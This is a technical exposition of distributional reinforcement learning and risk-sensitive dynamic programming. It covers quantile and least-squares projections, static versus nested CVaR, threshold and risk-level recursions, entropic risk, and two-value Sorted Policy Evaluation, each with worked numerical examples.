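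Bellemare and colleagues' C51 algorithm places 51 atoms on a fixed grid, which runs from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4 in their experiments, and adjusts their probabilities. When an update produces a value between two grid points, the projection divides its probability between them, with the larger share going to the nearer point. For a value of 1.9, 75% of the probability goes to 2.0 and 25% to 1.6, which preserves the mean. Values outside the grid move to its nearest end, so a return of −500 counts as −10. If the tail matters, the grid must cover the worst possible return. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a later proof that such algorithms contract in the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities by their squared differences, although the projection does not minimise a Wasserstein distance.

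In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed the arrangement with QR-DQN, which fixes the probability of each of its N atoms at 1/N and adjusts their locations. Because the locations are not tied to a grid, their range is not limited. Placing atom i at the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoint of its share of the probability, minimises W₁. The update followed by this projection is a γ-contraction in W_∞, so it has a unique fixed point, which generally only approximates the true distribution.

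With one atom, the level is 1/2 and the projection returns the median. Ordinary dynamic programming uses the mean, so Achab and Neu conclude that this method is not an appropriate generalisation of it. They minimise W₂ instead. For a single atom q, the objective is ∫ (F⁻¹(τ) − q)² dτ, a least-squares problem whose solution is the mean. With one atom per state and action, applying the distributional operator and then taking the mean gives the ordinary Bellman update. With N equally weighted atoms, each atom becomes the mean of its slice of the distribution. Achab and Neu's own method uses two atoms with unequal weights.

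The two projections differ visibly on the earlier distribution with outcomes −5, −1, 4 and 8, probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and a mean of 1:

| Number of atoms | Quantile projection | Its mean | Least-squares projection | Its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 4 | 1.5 | −2.6, 4.6 | 1 |
| 4 | −5, −1, 4, 8 | 1.5 | −4.2, −1, 2, 7.2 | 1 |

The quantile projection can also lose rare disasters. Suppose an undiscounted process lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has a 0.1% chance of a crash, which gives a reward of −1,000 and ends the run. All other rewards are 0. About 9.5% of runs crash. With 200 atoms, the number that Dabney and colleagues used on video games, the lowest quantile level is 0.25%. The chance of a crash at the last step is below that level, so the projection puts every atom at 0. The same happens at each earlier step, so the computed distribution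 contains no crashes. The least-squares projection keeps the correct mean of −95.2, but it averages crashes with safe runs, so its lowest atom at the last step is −200. A fixed grid that includes 0 and −1,000 gives the crash probability exactly.

When the kernel is unknown, the algorithm must also learn from sampled transitions, and minimising a Wasserstein distance to individual samples gives the wrong answer. If a reward is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability with the smallest average W₁ distance to single samples is 1, not 0.7. C51 avoids this by minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence on its grid, and QR-DQN by using quantile regression. For the quantile at level 0.1, each sample above the estimate raises it by 0.1 of a step, and each sample below lowers it by 0.9. These movements balance when 10% of samples fall below the estimate. More recent methods,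 including the one in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026), replace atoms with flow models, which are neural networks that transform random noise into samples of the return.

### Evaluating the risk of a fixed policy

A planner can compute some statistics of the return without its full distribution. The second moment, for example, follows from the reward and the first two moments at the next step, so a planner can compute the variance with two numbers per state. CVaR has no known recursion of this kind, so a planner has to approximate the distribution first.

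Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the resulting error for processes with H steps and no discounting. If returns lie in an interval of length Δ, one quantile projection moves the distribution by at most Δ/2N in W₁. Later updates do not enlarge this error, so the total is at most HΔ/2N. For an expected utility E[f(Z)], or a mean that gives different weights to different quantiles, the error is then at most

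L · HΔ/2N,

where L limits how steeply f, or the function that defines the weights, can rise. For CVaR at level α, L is 1/α.

Since Δ can grow with H, the bound can grow with the square of the horizon. Marthe and colleagues tested it on a chain of 70 steps with a reward of 0 or 1 at each, using 1,000 atoms. The bound on the W₁ error is 2.45, about twice the measured error. For CVaR at level 0.1, the bound is 24.5, about a third of the range of possible returns, and reducing it to 1 would take 24,500 atoms. In the crash example, the true CVaR at level 0.05 is −1,000 and the computed one is 0. The bound on this error is 5,000, which is correct but too loose to be useful. These bounds cover only compression error and assume that the transition kernel is correct.

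### Choosing a policy is harder

The contraction result requires a fixed policy. If the update instead selects the action with the highest mean, a small error can change the action and with it the entire distribution. Bellemare and colleagues show this with an undiscounted process in which one state leads to another that offers two actions. The first action gives a reward of 0. The second gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so it is better by 0.01 on average. If the estimate for the second action is 0.99 or −1.01 with equal probability and all other estimates are correct, the largest W₁ error is 0.02. The update then selects the first action and assigns the earlier state a return that is always 0, which is at distance 1 from the correct distribution. The largest error in the means nevertheless falls from 0.02 to 0.01. In general, the means converge as usual, but the distributions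 may keep switching between those of different policies with equal means.

A cautious planner would replace the mean with another criterion, such as CVaR, and choose the action that scores best in each state. Marthe and colleagues asked which criteria make this procedure optimal for the whole episode. They assume exact distributions, so projection does not cause the obstacles they find. A suitable criterion must satisfy two conditions.

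The first is independence, which requires that mixing two distributions with the same third distribution never reverses how the criterion ranks them. CVaR violates this. Suppose that a fair coin sends the agent either Right, where it receives 100, or Left, where it chooses between a certain 4 and an equal chance of 0 or 10. At level 0.5, the CVaR of the two options at Left is 4 and 0, so the recursion selects the certain 4. Over the whole episode, however, the worst half of outcomes is all the runs that go Left. The CVaR is then 4 with the certain option and 5 with the gamble, so the recursion has chosen the wrong action.

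The second condition, translation, is that adding the same amount to every return in both distributions must not reverse the preference between them. The expected square root of the return violates this condition. A certain return of 4 scores 2, while an equal chance of 0 or 12 scores 1.73, so the certain return is better. If the agent has already earned 100, the scores become 10.20 and 10.29, and the gamble is better. A recursion that runs backwards from the end does not have access to the amount already earned.

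Together the conditions leave very little. By the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous criterion that satisfies independence ranks distributions by E[f(Z)] for some function f. Let φ(h) be the certain amount that is as good as an equal chance of 0 or h. Translation requires this equivalence to survive the addition of any amount x:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

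Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = βf′(x), where β is the constant 4φ″(0). The solutions are straight lines and exponentials. The only continuous criteria that the recursion can optimise exactly are therefore the generalised means

U_λ(Z) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)],

with the ordinary mean as the limit when λ goes to 0, along with criteria that rank distributions in the same way.

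A negative λ makes the criterion cautious. At λ = −1, a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0, while an equal chance of 1 or −1 scores −0.43. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ + λσ²/2. The generalised mean is not coherent, because doubling the stakes to 2 or −2 more than doubles the size of the score, to −1.33. It still has a robust interpretation, because with θ = −1/λ it equals the term −θ log E[exp(−Z/θ)] in the formula for Kullback–Leibler sets. If the true distribution of trajectories lies within divergence ρ of the nominal one, the mean return is at least U_λ − θρ.

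Generalised means also satisfy a Bellman equation with one number per state, so they can be optimised without computing the distribution. Discounting narrows the choice further, because a fixed λ no longer works when γ is below 1. The planner must change λ at every step, and the policy then depends on time.

The difficulty was known earlier. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, studied a six-state process in which the agent maximises its mean return subject to at least a 50% chance of a positive return. The best deterministic policy earns 1.12 on average. Enforcing the constraint separately in each state reduces this to 0.92, though with randomised policies the mean falls only from 1.32 to 1.29. They also question the objective. In the coin example, whole-episode CVaR favours gambling after Left only because Right would have yielded 100, which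 can no longer happen. On this view, the recursion's choice is reasonable and whole-episode CVaR is the wrong objective. A designer who has to limit losses across many episodes may still want to use whole-episode CVaR. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, show that dynamic programming can optimise it if the state includes a running total of past rewards.

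### Agents that still act on the mean

C51 and QR-DQN avoid these difficulties by selecting the action with the highest mean return. They therefore rank a safe action and a risky one equally if their means are equal, even though the computed distributions differ. The greedy policy in *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also maximises the expected return.

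Learning the distribution improved performance. Across 57 Atari games, DQN, which predicts only mean returns, had a median score of 79% of a human baseline, compared with 178% for C51 and 211% for QR-DQN. All three agents choose the action with the highest mean return, so risk aversion cannot explain the gain. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that distributions give a neural network more stable targets. In Space Invaders, for instance, the predicted distribution keeps the returns from losing and surviving separate instead of averaging them into a return that never occurs.

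An agent can select actions by the lower tail of the return distribution to avoid risk or by the upper tail to seek it, and Morimura and colleagues define a CVaR for each. In their experiment, they used the upper tail to encourage exploration early in training, then gradually widened it until the criterion was the ordinary mean. According to Marthe and colleagues, agents that select actions by a reweighted mean can also learn faster or get higher average returns, even though they are not guaranteed to optimise that criterion.

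Even a correct return distribution describes only chance under one transition kernel, so it omits any disaster that the nominal model excludes.

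## Controlling tail risk over a whole episode

As the coin example in the last section showed, choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state does not always give the best CVaR for the whole episode. A planner can instead optimize nested risk, which keeps the recursion but changes the objective by applying the risk measure at every step. Or it can optimize static risk, which applies the measure once, to the whole return, but requires adding information to the state.

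### One budget for the episode or a new one at every step

Suppose an episode consists of three fair coin flips, each with reward +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let α be 1/2. The mean return is 0. The return is −3 with probability 1/8 and −1 with probability 3/8, and these outcomes make up the worst half of the distribution. The static CVaR is therefore (−3/8 − 3/8)/0.5 = −1.5.

Nested CVaR works backwards from the last flip. The worst half of that flip is tails, so its CVaR is −1. Before the second flip, the planner adds this −1 to that flip's payoff of +1 or −1. The total is 0 or −2, so the CVaR is −2. The same step before the first flip gives −3, the worst total possible.

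At level 1/2, the adversary from the first section can at most double the probability of an outcome. Static risk applies this limit to complete sequences, while nested risk applies it to each flip. Under nested risk, the adversary can therefore raise the probability of tails from 0.5 to 1 on every flip, which makes three tails in a row eight times as likely.

| Sequences | Fair coin | Static worst case | Nested worst case |
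|---|---|---|---|
| Three tails | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Two tails, one head | 3/8 | 3/4 | 0 |
| One tail, two heads | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Three heads | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean return | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

Nested CVaR is thus a robust MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular set, which contains every next-state distribution whose ratio to the nominal one is at most 1/α. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, note that this link extends to coherent risk measures in general. The results for rectangular sets also apply, including the contraction and the existence of an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Cheng and Jaimungal (2022), in *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes*, prove that such a policy exists for a wider class of nested measures, with continuous states and randomised actions. They attribute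 the success of the recursion to time consistency, which static CVaR lacks. Time consistency means that a better score at every later stage guarantees a better score now.

The gap between the two values widens as the episode gets longer. For 100 flips at level 1/2, the static CVaR is −7.96 and the nested CVaR is −100. Static CVaR grows in magnitude roughly with the square root of the number of flips, because good and bad luck partly cancel, whereas the nested adversary removes all good luck. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes nested policies as often too conservative and harder to interpret.

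Static CVaR, however, gives little protection against a persistent error in the model. If the coin lands tails 60% of the time, the mean return over 100 flips is −20, well below the static value of −7.96. The static guarantee covers only models that make no sequence more than twice as likely, and over 100 flips a constant bias meets this condition only if the chance of tails is at most 50.35%. A nested measure at level 5/6 allows each flip a 60% chance of tails, and its value is exactly −20. Static CVaR therefore suits a planner who trusts the kernel but fears bad luck over an episode. If the kernel may be wrong at every step, a nested measure is more suitable, with its level set by how large the error at one step could be.

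### Why the past matters, and how a threshold repairs the recursion

Bellman's principle is that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Under static CVaR, it can. Suppose that a fair coin pays 0 or 5 and then leads to the same state in both cases. There the agent chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. With α = 1/2, the four deterministic policies give:

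| Choice after 0 | Choice after 5 | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 4 | Certain 4 | 4 |
| Certain 4 | Gamble | 4 |
| Gamble | Certain 4 | 4.5 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 2.5 |

The best policy gambles after 0 and plays safe after 5. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot distinguish these cases, and its CVaR is at most 4 even if it randomises.

Bäuerle and Ott found a remedy in *Markov decision processes with average-value-at-risk criteria* (2011). They start from another formula for CVaR. Let R be the return and write (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0. Then

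CVaR at level α = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[(b − R)₊] }

Here b is a threshold, and (b − R)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below b. Raising b by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and the second by P(R < b)/α times that amount. The expression therefore rises until a fraction α of the outcomes lies below b, so the best b is the quantile of the return at level α.

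To find the best policy, a planner maximises over both b and π, and can do so in either order:

max over π of CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over π of E[(b − R)₊] }

For a fixed target b, the inner problem is to minimise an expected shortfall. An expectation allows a Bellman recursion as long as the state contains everything that affects the final shortfall. Adding the amount still needed to reach the target to the state is enough. After a reward r, the target b becomes (b − r)/γ, where dividing by γ compensates for the lower weight of later rewards.

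In the example, γ is 1. With b = 9, the agent still needs 9 after a first payoff of 0. The certain 4 would leave a shortfall of 5, while the gamble would leave a shortfall of 9 or 0, which averages 4.5, so the agent gambles. After a first payoff of 5, the agent needs only 4, so it takes the certain 4 and has no shortfall. The expected shortfall over both first payoffs is 2.25, and the formula gives 9 − 2 × 2.25 = 4.5. The planner chooses b = 9 because solving the inner problem for thresholds of 4, 8 and 10 and applying the same formula gives only 4 each time.

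### Distributions with a running total

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine this idea with distributional dynamic programming. They add a number c, called the stock, to the state and, after each reward r, update c to (c + r)/γ. For CVaR, the stock starts at −b, so it is the missing amount with its sign reversed. For each pair (s, c), the method stores a distribution of the future return G and scores it by E[f(c + G)] for a function f. With f(x) = min(x, 0), the score is minus the expected shortfall.

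In value iteration, the planner uses the distributional Bellman update to compute a return distribution for each action at each pair (s,c), then keeps the distribution with the highest score. Policy iteration computes the full return distributions of the current policy, then improves the policy by choosing the best-scoring action at each pair. Other choices of f cover other goals, such as f(x) = −|x|, with which the agent tries to obtain a return of exactly −c.

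Both procedures need an objective with two properties:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one set of distributions scores at least as well as another at every pair (s,c), it must still do so after any random choice of the pair.
- Indifference to γ: multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their ranking.

If either property fails, then in some processes a policy that is greedy with respect to the optimal return distributions is not optimal. Every objective of the form E[f(c + G)] has the first property, but CVaR does not, so the planner has to optimize it indirectly, through the threshold.

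For infinite discounted processes, the proofs also require that the score differ between two distributions by at most L times their W₁ distance. If the score jumps, an agent can end up postponing a reward forever. Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive 0, and the objective is the probability of a positive return. Taking the reward after any finite delay is optimal, so waiting one more step always appears harmless, but an agent that waits at every step never receives the reward. Whether the L condition is strictly necessary remains open.

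When all three conditions hold, the policy obtained after n rounds of value iteration falls short of the best score by at most

Lγⁿ [ D₁/(1 − γ) + D₂ ]

Here D₁ is the largest distance one update can move the initial guess, and D₂ is the largest distance between that guess and the return distribution of any policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the initial guess is a return of 0. Then D₁ is at most 1, D₂ is at most 10, and L is 1 for the shortfall, so the bound is 20 × 0.9ⁿ. An accuracy of 0.1 takes 51 updates. The CVaR formula divides the shortfall by α, so the same accuracy for CVaR at level 0.05 takes 79 updates. These figures assume that the planner stores the distributions exactly and covers every value of the stock.

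Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent, DηN, which extends QR-DQN by adding the stock as an input to the neural network. They tested how it handled CVaR in a four-by-four grid with a safe exit that gives a reward of 1 and another exit that gives 3 but is surrounded by cells that give a reward of −2 half the time. They trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained agent for 200 episodes at each of nine risk levels from 0.01 to 0.99. At low levels it went to the safe exit, and at higher levels it took the risky one more often. Each trained agent used the same network for all nine levels, because only the initial stock changed.

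Some runs ended with a return of 0, a poor result at any level. Estimation errors had made all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, the division by γ kept increasing the amount it still needed, until no reward in the grid was large enough.

A harder test used the video game Pong, with a target score instead of a tail risk. The agent averaged 1.90 for a target of 2 and −3.97 for a target of −4, but only 2.26 for a target of 4, probably because training produced few episodes with such high scores. The researchers had to shorten episodes from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, because at γ = 0.997 and 15 actions a second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts for only about 0.32. They also had to recompute each recorded episode with other initial stocks, and could not reproduce the results without this step. The experiments show that one network can act on its running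 total, but the evidence on CVaR comes only from the small grid.

For finite horizons, *Yet another distributional Bellman equation*, by Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, removes the restriction to particular objectives. It treats the joint distribution of the current state and the accumulated reward as the state of a larger planning problem. A backward recursion over these distributions can optimise CVaR without a threshold, as well as any other continuous function of the final distribution. The drawback is that the value function's argument has one coordinate for every combination of state and accumulated reward.

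### A reward at every step

Bäuerle and Ott's original recursion has a practical defect. All rewards in the enlarged process are 0 until the end, when the agent is penalized for its shortfall. An infinite process never reaches that end, so an initial guess of 0 stays at 0 under every update. Muni and colleagues prove that 0 is the only bounded fixed point, although it contains no information about risk. The recursion converges to the right answer only within a narrow class of unbounded functions, and it would be hard to keep a neural network inside that class.

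Their solution is to pay the agent at each step for the reduction in the shortfall. If the agent still needs m and receives r, the step reward is

(m)₊ − (m − r)₊

In the earlier example with b = 9, a payoff of 5 reduces the shortfall from 9 to 4 and gives a step reward of 5. A gamble that pays 10 when the shortfall is 9 gives a step reward of only 9, since the last unit doesn't reduce the shortfall. Over an episode, the discounted step rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so maximising their sum is the same problem as before. The resulting operator is a γ-contraction on all bounded functions, and its fixed point gives the optimal static CVaR. The same step reward follows from a general construction by Ávila Pires and colleagues, which turns suitable functions f into ordinary rewards.

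The missing amount is a continuous quantity, so a planner must round it to a grid. If the rewards are never positive, rounding in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. The policy from the lower bound is guaranteed to do at least as well as that bound. For a grid spacing Δ, each bound is within

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

of the optimum. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, an accuracy of 0.1 needs a spacing of about 0.00056, or some 36,000 grid values for every state. This is a worst-case requirement, and Muni and colleagues used 5,000 values in their main experiment. A simulated robot crossed a grid in which each step cost 1 and each crater cost 10. At low α it obtained a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and as α fell through the range from 0.6 to 0.5 it switched to a longer route with fewer craters. These tests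 stored all values in a table, and the method still lacks a test with neural networks.

The step reward also makes it possible to calculate how many samples a planner needs when the kernel is unknown. Chávez and Li use the same device for episodes of T steps with costs between 0 and 1, and assume that a simulator can sample any state and action on demand. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples that is enough for an error of ε grows as

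|S||A|T³L²/ε² to evaluate a policy, and |S||A|T⁴L²/ε² to find a near-optimal one.

The constant L limits how steeply the transformed cost can rise. It is 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR, so at α = 0.05 this general bound is 400 times as large for CVaR as for the mean. The bound also treats other static worst cases over sets of trajectory distributions, but some of these cannot be estimated reliably from any number of samples fixed in advance. This happens when the divergence defining the set grows only in proportion to the density ratio, as total variation does, because the adversary can then put substantial weight on an outcome too rare to appear in the samples. Kullback–Leibler divergence grows faster than the ratio, so it avoids the problem.

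### Tracking the risk level instead

A rival approach tracks the adversary's remaining budget with a level, which is lower when more budget is left and reaches 1 when none is. In the coin example, the static adversary starts at level 0.5 and gives the first flip a 3/4 chance of tails, 1.5 times the true probability. The planner multiplies the level by this ratio, which gives 0.75 after tails. The ratio for heads is 0.5, so the level after heads is 0.25. After two tails the level is 1, so the last flip stays fair. If the first flip is heads, the adversary makes both remaining flips tails, and the level again ends at 1.

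This rule gives an exact recursion for the CVaR of a policy that depends only on the current state. If y is the level at state s, and ξ(s′) is the ratio that the adversary applies to the successor s′, then without discounting

CVaR_y(s) = min over ξ of Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ξ(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + CVaR_{yξ(s′)}(s′) ]

where no ratio exceeds 1/y and the new probabilities add up to 1. For the coins, the first step gives 0.75 × (−1 − 0.67) + 0.25 × (1 − 2) = −1.5, as before.

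Chow and colleagues (2015) proposed finding the best policy by adding a maximum over actions at each state and level. This was attractive because levels lie between 0 and 1, whereas a running total may have a very wide range, and because a single computation would apparently solve the problem for every initial α. Many later methods built on the idea, until Hau, Delage and colleagues published a counterexample in *On dynamic programming decompositions of static risk measures in Markov decision processes* (2023).

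The error already appears in the example where a coin pays 0 or 5. Let y be the level after a payoff of 0. The level after 5 is then 1 − y, since the two must average 1/2. After 0, the certain option has the higher CVaR if y is below 5/6, and the gamble does if y is above 5/6. Against an agent that switches at this point, the adversary's best choice is y = 5/6. The recursion therefore returns 5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 9 = 4.83, but no policy has a CVaR above 4.5.

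The recursion is mistaken because it lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has set the level. In the real process, the agent commits to one action after a payoff of 0, and this action determines which runs form the worst half. If it plays safe in both cases, the worst half is every run that starts with 0, so y = 1 and the CVaR is 4. If it gambles after 0, the worst case has y = 1/2 and the CVaR is 4.5. At y = 5/6 the recursion treats the two actions as equal, so the agent may end up with the worse one.

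Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the recursion never understates the static CVaR of a policy, and that it is exact only if some worst case over whole trajectories fits a consistent record of levels. Such a record must reproduce the adversary's ratio for each complete trajectory, respect the limits at every step, and lead the policy to the actions it actually took. In the counterexample of Hau and colleagues, the recursion sets the level in one state to 0.5, and at that level the policy selects the second of three actions. The true worst case for that action requires a level of 1, but at level 1 the policy would select the first action, so no consistent record exists.

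In the same process, no single policy is best for all risk levels. Initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each have a different optimal action in that state, but the level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level therefore cannot choose the optimal action in every case. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level. This advice applies to methods that track the level. If a method tracks a threshold instead, the inner problem does not involve α, so one computation over all thresholds can serve every risk level, and the planner then picks a different starting threshold for each.

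### Why entropic risk is easier

The entropic measure is the generalised mean U_λ from the last section, and it doesn't require a running total or a level. If the agent has already earned x, the exponential in the formula becomes exp(λ(x + Z)) = exp(λx) · exp(λZ), so past rewards multiply the score of every possible future by the same positive factor and cannot change which action is best. Static and nested entropic risk are also equal, because the exponential at one step cancels the logarithm from the next. For the three coins at λ = −1, each flip contributes −0.43, and both calculations give a total of −1.30.

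In the robust interpretation, the adversary incurs a penalty of θ = −1/λ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence. The log of a trajectory's probability ratio is the sum of the logs at each step, so a penalty on the whole episode splits into a separate penalty at each step, with no need to track earlier steps. CVaR instead caps the product of the ratios. How much the adversary can change the probabilities at one step therefore depends on how much it changed them earlier, which the CVaR level records.

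Entropic risk does not refer to a chosen fraction of bad outcomes, but it does provide a bound on CVaR. A distribution whose ratios are at most 1/α has a divergence of at most log(1/α) from the nominal one, so for every θ above 0

CVaR at level α ≥ U_λ − θ log(1/α)

For the three coins at α = 1/2, the best choice is θ ≈ 1.28, which guarantees a CVaR of at least −1.96. The true CVaR is −1.5.

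## Two-value dynamic programming and its worst-case reading

The exact methods for static CVaR add a continuous variable to the state, either a running total or a risk level. Achab and Neu leave the state unchanged and store two numbers for each state and action, a lower value for the worst fraction α of outcomes and an upper value for the rest. This takes twice the memory of ordinary dynamic programming. The two values also have a robust interpretation as the worst and best cases over a set of transition kernels. However, the lower value can lie well above the true CVaR, so it can understate the tail risk.

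### The best two atoms

The method replaces each return distribution with two atoms, Q₁ with probability α and Q₂ with probability 1 − α. Among all such pairs, it uses the one at the smallest W₂ distance from the original distribution. The quantile function of the two-atom distribution equals Q₁ up to level α and Q₂ above it, so the squared distance is a sum of two parts:

∫ (F⁻¹(τ) − Q₁)² dτ for τ from 0 to α, plus ∫ (F⁻¹(τ) − Q₂)² dτ for τ from α to 1.

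As in the single-atom case, the average of F⁻¹ over its interval minimises each part. The best Q₁ is therefore the CVaR at level α, and the best Q₂ is the mean of the remaining outcomes. For the earlier outcomes −5, −1, 4 and 8 at α = 0.7, the atoms are −1.43 and 6.67.

### Sorted Policy Evaluation

To evaluate a fixed policy π, Achab and Neu start from any guess and repeat an update that they call Sorted Policy Evaluation. For each state s and action a, it has three steps:

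1. Collect the possible returns. Each next state s′ and next action a′ contributes r(s,a,s′) + γQ₁(s′,a′) with probability αP(s′|s,a)π(a′|s′), and r(s,a,s′) + γQ₂(s′,a′) with probability (1 − α)P(s′|s,a)π(a′|s′).
2. Sort these returns from lowest to highest.
3. Starting from the lowest, take returns until their probabilities add up to α, splitting the last one if necessary. Their mean is the new Q₁(s,a), and the mean of the rest is the new Q₂(s,a).

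The first step applies the distributional Bellman operator to the two-atom distributions, and the other two project the result.

The update is a γ-contraction because the distributional Bellman operator shrinks the largest gap between matching quantiles by a factor of γ, and averaging quantiles cannot widen that gap. Repeated updates therefore converge to a unique pair of values from any starting point.

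The third step divides up the probability without losing any, so α times the new lower value plus 1 − α times the new upper value is the mean of all the collected returns. This weighted average follows the ordinary Bellman update exactly, and at the fixed point

αQ₁(s,a) + (1 − α)Q₂(s,a) = Q(s,a).

The compression to two atoms therefore causes no error in the mean. It affects only how far apart the two values are.

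A round takes on the order of (|S||A|)² log(|S||A|) operations for a policy that may take any action. For a deterministic policy, this falls to |S|²|A| log|S|, which is more than ordinary value iteration only by the logarithmic factor from sorting. That factor disappears if the reward does not depend on the next state, because discounting and adding a constant do not change the order, so one sort works for all states and actions.

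### A two-state example

Achab and Neu illustrate the method on a process with two states, two actions and γ = 1/2. The actions have no names in the original, but "Stay" and "Roll" describe what they do:

| State | Stay | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward 1, remain in state 1 | Reward 0.5, then either state with probability 1/2 |
| 2 | Reward 2, remain in state 2 | Reward 2.5, then either state with probability 1/2 |

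The optimal values are 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and both actions attain them. In state 1, for instance, Stay is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and Roll is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. However, only Stay gives a certain return.

Take the policy that always rolls, and let α be 1/2. Starting from 0, the values in state 1 develop as follows:

| Round | Lower value | Upper value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
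| 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 2.125 | 1.625 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | 2.3125 | 1.8125 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The values in state 2 converge to 3.5 and 4.5. In one more update from state 1, the possible returns are 0.5 plus half of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5, which gives 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75 with probability 1/4 each. The lower two average 1.5 and the upper two average 2.5, which confirms the limit.

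These values equal the true CVaRs. The return from state 1 is 1 + 2(B₁/2 + B₂/4 + B₃/8 + …), where Bₜ is 1 if roll t leads to state 2 and 0 otherwise. The sum in brackets has random binary digits, so it is uniform on [0,1] and the return is uniform on [1,3]. The lower half of the return distribution has mean 1.5 and the upper half has mean 2.5.

The method is exact here because the first roll determines which half a run belongs to. Returns from state 1 are at most 3 and returns from state 2 are at least 3, so the worst half is all the runs whose first roll leads to state 1. Computing the mean of that half requires only the ordinary value of state 1, which the method keeps exactly.

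### The lower value as a worst case

The robust interpretation splits each state s into a bad-luck substate s⁻ and a good-luck substate s⁺. Rewards are the same in both, and the agent sees only s, so it acts the same way in both. An adversary chooses a kernel K on the doubled state space. For every state s, action a and next state t, K must satisfy

αK(t⁻|s⁻,a) + (1 − α)K(t⁻|s⁺,a) = αP(t|s,a)

αK(t⁺|s⁻,a) + (1 − α)K(t⁺|s⁺,a) = (1 − α)P(t|s,a)

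K(t⁻|s⁻,a) ≥ [α/(1 − α)] K(t⁺|s⁻,a)

The two equations require the substates to average back to the original process. If a run starts in the bad-luck substate with probability α, it moves between the original states according to P, and its chance of being in a bad-luck substate stays at α. The inequality makes bad luck persistent, in that a run that goes from s⁻ to t lands in t⁻ with probability at least α.

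Achab and Neu prove that the lower value of s is the lowest expected return from s⁻ over all such kernels, and the upper value is the highest expected return from s⁺. A single kernel attains both. In the example, this kernel sends every roll from 1⁻ to state 1 and every roll from 1⁺ to state 2. In both cases, the next substate is bad or good with equal probability. The value of 1⁻ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

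The proof starts from the sorting step. Taking the lowest returns until their probabilities reach α is the same as choosing a total probability of α to minimize the mean. Dividing the chosen probabilities by α gives the transitions out of s⁻, and dividing the rest by 1 − α gives those out of s⁺. This covers a single step. The proof must still show that the adversary cannot gain by planning several steps ahead, for example by accepting a higher value in one bad-luck substate to obtain a lower one elsewhere.

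It cannot, because the two substates of t always average to the ordinary value V(t). If v is the value of t⁻, the value of t⁺ must be (V(t) − αv)/(1 − α). The contribution of t to the expected future return from s⁻ then contains v multiplied by

K(t⁻|s⁻,a) − [α/(1 − α)] K(t⁺|s⁻,a),

which the third condition keeps at or above 0. A lower value in one bad-luck substate can therefore never raise the value of another, so the adversary can minimise one step at a time.

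This set of kernels is not rectangular, because the adversary can make a transition more likely from s⁻ only by making it less likely from s⁺. Evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets, but here the averaging property keeps it easy.

The theorem applies only if all actions a policy may take in a given state have the same pair of values. Deterministic policies satisfy this condition. A policy that chooses between Stay and Roll with equal probability does not, because its values in state 1 are 1.83 and 2.17 for Stay but 1.5 and 2.5 for Roll. Sorted Policy Evaluation still converges for such a policy, but the theorem's interpretation does not apply to the results.

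The lower value is the lowest mean over a set of models, so (1 − γ) times the lower value, as a function of the rewards, also satisfies all four coherence properties. The factor 1 − γ makes the scaled value of a constant reward c equal to c.

### The gap to the true tail mean

In a run that starts in s⁻, no trajectory is more than 1/α times as likely as it is under P. The static CVaR is the lowest mean over all trajectory distributions with this property, whereas the lower value is the lowest mean over only those that some permitted K can produce. The static CVaR therefore cannot exceed the lower value. Achab and Neu state this as a corollary but give no example of the size of the gap, which can be large.

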